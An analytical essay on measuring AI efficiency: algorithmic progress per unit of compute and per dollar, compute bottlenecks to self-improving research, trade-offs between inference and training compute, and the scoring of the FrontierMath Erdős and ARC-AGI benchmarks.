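*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) measures accuracy per unit of power for models that run on personal computers and similar local hardware. Like Perrier's measure, this does not penalize a model for taking longer. The paper reports a 5.3-fold improvement between 2023 and 2025 from better models and better chips together. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) cite the same research for a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant, which leaves about 1.7-fold for the chips. They say the 3.1-fold gain is similar to their own estimate of algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, but 3.1-fold over two years is only about 1.8-fold a year.

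### Capability per dollar

Training prices reflect even more causes. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a more accurate network, fell tenfold. In a public contest with the same target, the cost of training fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, partly because of cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the hardware.

Gundlach and colleagues studied the price of using trained models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a test, so longer reasoning raised the price. The tests covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On the science test, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest range of scores but only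 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the *best* models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even as the cost of reaching a given score falls. Suppose the best model one year scores 60% for $100. The next year, a 60% score costs only $15, but the new best model scores 80% and costs $800, eight times as much as the previous best. On the science test, progress at a constant price was only about half as fast as progress overall.

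To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues first removed the effect of falling profit margins by using only the price trend for open models. Any company can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year. This gain includes distillation and better data, because they count every technical improvement other than hardware as algorithmic. A distilled model can be cheap to run even if its teacher was very expensive to train.

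*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay, lists this threefold estimate beside the 8-month halving time from the 2024 study of pre-training and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The figures are very close, but the threefold estimate measures the cost of using models and the 8-month estimate measures the compute for training them, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

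*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the whole market, not just the best value. A conventional price index follows the price of each model over time. If a model costs $10 per million tokens and a better one arrives at the same price, the index does not change, even though buyers now get more for their money. Zhu instead estimated how price varied with capability each month and calculated what a fixed level of capability would cost. The data include 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the conventional method shows prices per token falling by about 7% a year, while Zhu's main index shows a fall of about 40% (95% interval: 10% to 59%).

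A 40% fall makes a given capability only about 1.7 times cheaper each year, far less than the five to ten times in *The Price of Progress*. The two studies cover different periods and models, and Zhu's main index does not account for how many tokens a task takes. The result also depends heavily on the period chosen. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini appeared, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu's data cannot show whether the price per completed task rose or fell, partly because they use token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month.

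Zhu also found signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training for six of the nine tests that could be checked among those linking models on the capability scale. Removing those six tests hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it greatly reduced the estimated fall in prices under two of the three statistical methods, because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order. The price estimate therefore depends on whether test scores have equal steps, the question Michell raised.

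### Could better methods be enough?

Forecasters disagree about whether algorithms could keep improving quickly if compute stopped growing. This matters more now because AI systems may soon do much of the research, but they would still need compute to run experiments.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Take a simple production function in which labor, L, and experimental compute, E, have equal weight:

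research output = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Both inputs start at 1, and compute stays there while labor grows. (When σ is 0 or 1, the table uses the limit of the formula.)

| σ | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | almost 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | about 30 | no limit |

If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, adding researchers can raise output only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for leading AI developers. In their baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so a lack of compute need not stop rapid progress. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero and extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute. They acknowledge that their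 data on research compute and wages are limited.

The two models disagree about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The results on LSTMs and Transformers suggest that a good idea can also show little benefit at small scale. Both are reasons to think that large experiments are hard to replace. But very capable researchers might get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

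AI systems would also have to be able to do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do at first. In the model, greater efficiency provides more AI labor from the same compute, but only greater capability lets AI take over more of the tasks. The paper leaves experimental compute for later work, so the obstacle it describes is separate from limits on that compute.

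Even a good new algorithm may need a large training run to be of much use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, but doubling T raises capability to 400. The paper says Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that the usual model, capability = A × T, is wrong. That is too strong for experiments on such small networks.

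The same paper offers a more hopeful explanation of its results. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If that growth stopped, they might look for and find different algorithms. Epoch AI adds that gains from better data may not depend on scale in the same way, and notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

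Many forecasts reduce the dispute to a single number, r, the returns to research. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power of r. If r is above 1, AI systems that improve their own software could set off accelerating progress. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Several assume that efficiency has grown threefold a year. If the true rate is tenfold and research effort grew as assumed, r roughly doubles. But these estimates also credit research with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which would make r too high. According to the Epoch AI post, compute will probably be a serious bottleneck, though there is about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year.

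The case for a bottleneck is plausible but depends on small experiments and uncertain estimates of σ, while the case against it depends largely on algorithms that nobody has found yet. A method that works best at large scale needs a lot of compute, but not necessarily a growing amount, so a company whose hardware stopped growing today could still benefit from a new design suited to the compute it already has. But forecasters cannot assume that algorithms would keep improving three- or tenfold a year on fixed hardware, because those rates come from years when training runs were growing about fourfold a year.

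## Inference compute: buying results with longer thinking

Developers who cannot enlarge their training runs can get better results from a trained model by letting it use more compute on each task. In 2021, three years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, Andy Jones measured how much training this inference compute could replace in the board game Hex.

### Hex with two budgets

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using a method called AlphaZero. Before each move, AlphaZero searches possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate every position it reaches. Each of these positions is a *node*, and the number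 of nodes determines how much compute the move takes.

Jones rated the players by Elo, setting perfect play at zero. With searches of 64 nodes, the best players gained about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute until they approached perfect play. A player trained with twice as much compute as its opponent should therefore win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. The player with twice the compute also wins two-thirds of the time in a much simpler game, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Hex players might likewise have a pool of strategies that grows with compute, although Jones says the similar win rates could be a coincidence.

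A finished network can play with more or less search than it used in training, so Jones tested some of the 9×9 networks with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. Extra search made a network stronger, with gains that eventually leveled off. Among players of equal strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much search. Suppose a network trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP needs 225 nodes per move to reach a certain rating. Jones's exchange rate then gives:

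| Training compute (FLOP) | Nodes per move for the same rating |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 225 |
| 10¹⁶ | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 |

The trade-off between training and search ends in the last row, because a search needs at least one node. More training could still make the player stronger, but it could not reduce the search any further.

Whether the extra training saves compute overall depends on how many moves the network will play. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refits one of Jones's curves, gives the compute for each node as about 4.12 million FLOP. At that rate, going from the first row to the second takes 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP of extra training and saves 210 nodes per move, so the savings match the extra training compute after about 10 million moves. Going from the second row to the third takes ten times as much extra training and saves only 14 nodes per move, so the savings take about 1.6 billion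 moves to match it.

Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily, since a search uses so little compute. Jones thinks this is probably because a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar gains from training compute in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. But the rate at which search compute can replace training compute comes from one game on one board size.

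### How language models use more compute

A language model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The chain can include checks, corrections and fresh starts, so a model that goes wrong early may still reach the right answer.

Developers can also run the model many times on the same problem and choose among the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

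1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 1%, this is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. Somebody still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easy for a formal proof but hard for most other work. If a checker accepts every right answer and one in 200 wrong answers, about a third of the answers it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

Without a checker, a program can take the most common answer from many attempts, but this is sometimes less accurate than a single attempt, despite the extra compute. For example, if a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts but gives the same wrong answer in 40%, a vote among hundreds of attempts will almost always choose that wrong answer.

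A checker that can evaluate unfinished work saves far more computation than one that can test only complete solutions. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, one attempt in 1,024 will be entirely correct. The model therefore has to write about 10,000 steps on average if the checker can test only complete solutions, but 20 if it can test each step as it is written. AlphaZero's search benefits in a similar way because its network evaluates positions long before the game ends.

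Some products divide a task among several copies of a model. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Research uses 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one, and 15 times as many as a simple chat. Dividing the work helps partly because no single agent has to keep track of everything.

Two studies from 2024 drew attention to what ordinary language models could gain from these methods. Charlie Snell and colleagues found that, with the same total compute, a small model given extra inference could beat a model 14 times as large on problems the small model could sometimes solve, but the larger model did better on the hardest problems. The other study, *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling. It ran models up to thousands of times on each problem in several mathematics and programming tests and counted the best solution, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x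 Chart* (2025) recounts. Between about 20% and 80%, the share of problems solved typically rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

### Straight lines and rising costs

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition. One graph shows accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows it rising with the inference compute used for each answer. On the second graph, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%.

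That is 30 points for each tenfold increase, the same slope as the invented system B. Each added point raises the total compute by about 8%. If a score of 20% takes 1 unit, going from 20% to 21% takes another 0.08 units and going from 79% to 80% takes more than 7, though the two steps look the same size on a logarithmic compute axis.

Forethought thinks many people misread such charts as signs of healthy progress. Exponential growth in compute is typical of brute force, and the *Large Language Monkeys* results show how repeated guessing can produce a straight line. Suppose a test has four problems, and a model's chances of solving them in one attempt are 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Each problem takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before, so every tenfold increase in attempts adds roughly 25 points to the score, even though the model's reasoning doesn't improve.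 The line is straight because the problems vary so widely in difficulty.

Forethought guesses o1 did better than brute force but says the chart is not enough to tell. A fairer chart would include repeated sampling and people given more time. It would also compare models at overlapping budgets, which OpenAI did not do when it announced the ARC-AGI results of o3, o1's successor.

A better method may need less compute for every score, which moves the line to the left. Forethought is more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. Its example of a steeper line is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a chess program ignore moves that cannot affect its choice. At best, this halves the exponent in the number of positions the program must examine. With 30 possible moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead would take about 810,000 positions instead of 656 billion. In an early METR comparison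 on machine-learning research tasks, people's scores also rose more steeply with extra time than the models' scores did, but the models were from 2024 and included o1-preview.

How bad the returns look also depends on how performance is measured. In Hex, each tenfold increase in compute adds 500 Elo, which is a logarithmic gain. But 500 Elo multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 18, so the odds grow faster than compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* makes a similar point about Connect Four and Pentago, where playing strength follows a power law when it isn't expressed in Elo. For a user who pays to have problems solved, though, the share of problems solved is a reasonable measure, and by that measure the cost rises steeply.

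### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate with the same number of tokens, and it can teach the model to make good use of many more tokens. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, tried to separate these effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the earlier model he assumed it was built from, measuring the gains in percentage points.

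| Test | Gain with the same number of tokens | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longer reasoning used up to 30 times as many tokens. Two Epoch AI researchers had used the same data to attribute about half of the improvement to training, based on how well the reasoning model did with its thinking switched off. But as they noted, its answers in that mode were still about twice as long as the older model's, a difference Ord corrects for.

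His percentages still understate the contribution of training. The older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, because it had not been trained to use them. Reinforcement learning made the longer chains useful, so the second column of gains required both the training and the tokens. As with algorithms that work best at large scale, the data do not show how much of the joint gain to attribute to each.

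Later models also needed fewer tokens for the same result. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), finds that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. On a test where a tenfold increase in tokens adds 30 points, that improvement would add about 14 points for the same number of tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of science and software engineering. Ord says this would fit a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but he infers that increase from the pattern, so GPT-5 does not confirm the pattern.

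Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score with its reasoning effort set to low. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but the total cost fell only threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

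Longer reasoning does not always bring the usual gains. Ord notes that some combinations of model, method and test level off below 80% or improve more slowly. A model has a limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, which for GPT-5.6 Sol is a million tokens. When the reasoning no longer fits, the system has to compress the earlier part into a summary. Ord guesses, in an online comment, that the returns to longer reasoning fall slightly at that point, which most published curves don't reach.

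### FrontierMath Erdős at different budgets

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark shows how much a score can depend on the budget. It contains 68 conjectures posed or popularized by Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In September, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reported the results of five models, which had one attempt at each conjecture and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

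An accident makes it possible to see Astra's score at other budgets. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by excluding a disproof that had cost $405. The same run therefore gives these results:

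| Budget per conjecture | Resolved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | 0% |
| $225 | 1 | 1.5% |
| $300 | 2 | 2.9% |
| $450 | 3 | 4.4% |

These scores are approximate for any budget other than the one Astra was given. Astra had access to its remaining budget and paced its work accordingly, so it might have finished sooner with a limit of $200. The table still shows why Astra's 3% score should be reported with its $300 budget.

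Epoch then gave Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets or a different setup. Across all attempts it resolved five of the 68 conjectures:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. (The $20,000 figure matches 68 attempts at $300 each, but the failed attempts kept running, so the compute Astra used in that run must have cost nearer $37,000.) Spending more produced more solutions, but Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and resolved none. Repeated sampling suits a conjecture that a model solves on one attempt in three, but nobody knows whether resolving those 56 would take ten more attempts each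 or a better model.

The extra attempts do not form a scaling curve, because Epoch varied the setup and tried some conjectures more often than others. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study. The most expensive disproof of conjecture 74 cost almost six times as much as the cheapest, so luck also matters a great deal.

Part of each budget pays for translating an argument into Lean, which can be much harder than writing it for a human reader. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines. A model may therefore find a correct argument but reach its $300 limit before formalizing it.

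By October 29, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Without knowing how much compute OpenAI used, nobody can tell how much of these results came from a better model and how much from more compute.

### Will the cost burden last?

Ord thinks future progress will depend increasingly on expensive inference. He starts from the other o1 graph, where a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy only from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope of the inference graph. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much inference. A later OpenAI chart shows a roughly similar trend, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement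 learning.

Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute because it used so little to begin with. Raising it from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute increases total training compute by only about 9%. But once it equals pre-training compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached parity by July 2025. Ord concludes that developers will soon have to rely on longer reasoning, which, unlike training, adds to the compute needed for every answer.

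Ord also estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next, about 100 times as much pre-training, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He assumes that 100 times as much training is worth 1,000 times as much inference, citing Jones and a 2023 estimate by two Epoch AI researchers. But Jones's rate gives 15 × 15, or 225 times as much inference. Doubling the orders of magnitude, as Ord does, then gives about 50,000 instead of a million. Even that would be far out of reach for a company whose reinforcement learning already used as much compute as its pre-training, so the correction doesn't change Ord's conclusion. The greater uncertainty is whether an exchange rate from Hex applies to language models at all.

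Epoch AI replied in February 2026. It agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer outputs and that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve a result. But it doubts that the high cost will last, because the price of reaching a given capability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. If an AI system could first do a complex job for $50,000, a tenfold yearly fall would cut the price to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. On FrontierMath, the price fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

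Epoch also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning limited. Ord read his slopes from a few points on a chart without numbers on its horizontal axis. He did find a version with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold range, so the missing labels matter less than the small number of points. OpenAI also probably had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was still cheap, and in one smaller experiment, a better training method more than doubled the slope. Epoch has doubts about its own case too, because models may need a certain minimum size to be good general agents, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

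Ord and Epoch are partly talking about different buyers. As Epoch says, someone who wants last year's best performance can expect to pay much less for it, but someone who always wants the newest capability pays the high initial price each time, which is closer to Ord's concern. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends in their price data. In an analysis of a possible compute shortage, Epoch AI itself expects access to frontier capabilities to become more expensive while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models.

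Newer models also do longer tasks, so a higher bill doesn't prove that returns have worsened. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from spending more compute on the same task. Suppose one model uses $3 of compute on a job for which a person would charge $100, and its successor uses $30 on a job for which a person would charge $1,000. Both models cost 3% as much as the person. If the successor needed $30 for the $100 job, it would cost 30% as much. According to the post, costs should grow in proportion to the size of the task until a model nears the limit of its ability, after which each improvement takes more and more compute.

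Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. This is good evidence against the idea that recent progress has come mainly from spending more on tasks of the same size. But models fail half the time on tasks at that horizon. If users repeated failed attempts, and each had the same chance of success, the cost would be about 6%, plus the cost of finding out which attempts had failed. The figure is also an average for tasks that models can do, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of work like the Erdős conjectures, where most attempts fail.

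### More time or more intelligence?

Ord describes longer inference as giving a model more time to solve a problem instead of making it more intelligent. But under Legg and Hutter's definition, a model that thinks a hundred times as long and earns more reward is more intelligent, because the environment waits for each action. Chollet's formula gives a similar result if the model solves new tasks by reasoning longer, without further training.

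If intelligence is output divided by resources, as Yudkowsky suggested, a model that uses 100 times as much compute to raise its score from 20% to 80% almost certainly becomes less intelligent, because its output per unit of compute falls. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score more efficiently, with fewer tokens and at a lower price. Yudkowsky later proposed comparing systems with equal resources, which requires the whole curve of score against compute for each model. Jones's results come closest to the production function that Hanson wanted, with training and search as separate inputs and playing strength as the output.

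By Achille and Soatto's measure, proper time, short attempts can be better than long ones even when most of them fail. If a model solves a problem on 20% of 1,000-token attempts and 80% of 10,000-token attempts, the short attempts use fewer tokens per success, provided a reliable checker can identify the right answer. But a model can also score 20% on a test because its short attempts always solve a fifth of the problems and never solve the rest. Repeating them would then be useless, and only longer reasoning could help. Reported scores should therefore include both the number of attempts per problem and the length of each attempt.

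The unit of the limit matters too. FrontierMath Erdős limits dollars, while Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a related benchmark that allows a million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. The same dollar budget buys more compute when prices fall, so a model's score could rise between two runs without any change to the model. A token limit avoids this problem, but a token from a small model then counts the same as one from a much larger model that uses 50 times as much compute per token.

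## The ARC-AGI tests: scoring systems on efficiency

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two more, and it publishes what the leading scores cost to achieve. AI systems have now passed 90% on all three versions, though on the latest they did so under only one of the foundation's two test setups. It is still unclear whether they became efficient learners or reached these scores through specialized training and a lot of compute.

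### Puzzles that need little knowledge

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few pairs of colored grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a made-up example, the first grids might contain blue outlines, some closed and some broken, and in the second grids the closed ones would be filled with red. Most people would see the rule after two or three pairs.

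Nobody can calculate a system's priors, so the tests are designed to make most knowledge useless. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the tasks rely only on Core Knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and the difference between inside and outside. They avoid language, and each has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help.

This holds knowledge constant only if developers can't supply more of it, for example by training a model on millions of similar puzzles. The foundation therefore hides many of its tasks. It uses a semi-private set to test commercial models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and a private set for competitions, where entries run without internet access. Scores on the third set, which is public, are the weakest evidence because a developer can adjust a system until it does well on its tasks.

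### ARC-AGI-1: from brute force to o3

The first competition, held on Kaggle in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force. Its program had a library of hand-written operations and tried combinations of them until one turned every example input into the right output. A library of 100 operations, for example, would allow 10,000 two-step programs but 100 million four-step ones, so this method soon runs out of time. It resembles Levin's universal search with an imperfect checker, since a program can fit all the examples and still be wrong about the new grid.

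Making language models larger did not solve the problem by itself. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, even the newest models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without extended reasoning. Entrants in a 2024 competition raised the record on the private set to 53.5% with *test-time training*, in which a model keeps adjusting its parameters after it sees the new puzzle. The puzzle's three examples are too few to train on, so developers typically create more by rotating and recoloring the grids, train the model briefly on those, and then ask for an answer.

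On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize announced a "breakthrough high score" for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On the semi-private tasks, an early version scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of a little over five points for each tenfold increase. ARC Prize first estimated the cheaper setting at about $20 a task, then raised this to about $200 based on the price of a similar OpenAI model. The revised estimate would put the more expensive setting at over $30,000 a task. OpenAI had also trained o3 on most of the public training tasks, which the rules allowed, so the format was not new to o3.

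ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page now plots score against cost per task, which shows differences in efficiency that a list of scores would not. The page describes intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". As of July 2026, it showed only systems that had cost less than $10,000 to run. However, dollars are only a rough substitute for compute, and cost per task leaves out training.

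### ARC-AGI-2: higher scores at lower prices

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. It has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but a typical task combines several rules and takes people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The foundation had over 400 untrained people try the tasks to make sure they were solvable.

In May 2025 the best systems scored about 3%. By December, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a task, and a program that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers had reached 54% at about $30 a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in February 2026 for about $1 a task. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at a cost that Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls negligible. The rise from 54% to 90% therefore didn't come simply from spending more on each task.

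Kaggle entrants had much tighter limits, with about $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or $0.42 each. The 2025 winner was NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA. ARC Prize reports that it scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 a task. NVARC trained a 4-billion-parameter model on artificial puzzles and added test-time training. No entry reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

The foundation suspects that the commercial models also trained on artificial puzzles. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few hidden tasks would be very different from anything in training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that something like this happened with both of the first two tests, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its evidence comes from a prompt the foundation gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep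 Think, which presented the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colors. In its reasoning, the model still used the standard ARC colors, green for 3 and magenta for 6.

This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but not how many points it gained from them. The exposure is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online since 2019.

### Very small systems

Some researchers have instead looked for the least compute that can solve any of these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has about 7 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as most commercial language models. It drafts an answer, then improves it by passing it repeatedly through the same small network. ARC Prize reports that the model scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also describes CompressARC, which starts with no training and learns only from the puzzle it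 is solving. CompressARC solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Unlike a commercial model's cost per task, the 67 cents covers the whole run, including training, and excludes only failed experiments. Vakde trains the model on the training puzzles and the example pairs of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden.

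In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which uses no neural network, as a search for the program that best compresses the examples. Candidate programs compete and change over many generations, and hand-written routines for spotting patterns such as symmetry guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per task.

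| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Tasks | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | Public | Its developer |
| Tiny Recursive Model | about 40% | about 6% | Semi-private | The foundation |
| Vakde's Transformer | 44% | 7% | Public | Its developer |
| AlexNot | | 13.33% | Public | Its developers |
| NVARC | | 24% | Private | Kaggle competition |

Case and Danger say AlexNot is on par with the top three private-set scores of 2025 and over 5,000 times cheaper. The price difference is real, but the comparison of scores isn't fair, because AlexNot's score is on public tasks, which anyone building a system can look at. Their stronger result is on hidden tasks, where AlexNot combined with NVARC's program scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. There is time to run both because AlexNot finishes all 240 competition tasks in under five minutes.

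These systems show that a modest score needs very little compute. Like the invented systems A and B, they don't indicate how much compute a high score would need. Under Chollet's formula, AlexNot's hand-written routines also count as priors, although they cover the kinds of knowledge he thinks people are born with.

### ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaced single puzzles with small video games. Of its 135 games, 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press one of a few keys, click on a cell or, in some games, undo the last move. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one public game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a container and another pours paint, then use them to reproduce a picture in the corner.

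The score for each level compares the number of moves a person needed with the number the AI needed:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If the human figure is 10 moves and the AI takes 20, the AI earns (10/20)², or 25%. If it takes 100, it earns 1%. Without the square, an AI that needed twice as many moves as a person would get half the credit, which the foundation thought too generous. To save money, the foundation stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of moves, when the level is worth at most 4%.

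Later levels count for more because each level's weight is its number, so the weights in a five-level game total 15. Suppose an AI matches the human move count on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth, which earns 0.25 of that level's weight, and fails the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. A cap prevents it from making up for the failed level by using unusually few moves on the others.

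The human figure comes from ten people playing each game for the first time. At launch it was the second-best player's result, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. By April the foundation had switched to the upper median of those who finished the level, which is easier to match. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people completed each one, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

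The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says that counting moves combines data, time, compute and risk in one measure of efficiency. The count does reflect data and risk, since a player who explores less sees less of the game and has fewer chances to lose. But it doesn't reflect compute, because the rules exclude reasoning and tool use from the count, and the game waits for the player, like the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula. The score also doesn't account for how much training the model had before its first game. It measures sample efficiency within the game, and readers have to look at the leaderboard's separate cost axis to learn anything about compute.

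### From under 1% to 99.9%

Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% at a cost of about $10,000. The foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they did so badly, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports the results. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had found how to rotate the container by its fourth move and how to pour by its sixth, but it never worked out that it had to do one before the other. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout and wasted moves as a result.

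Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month.

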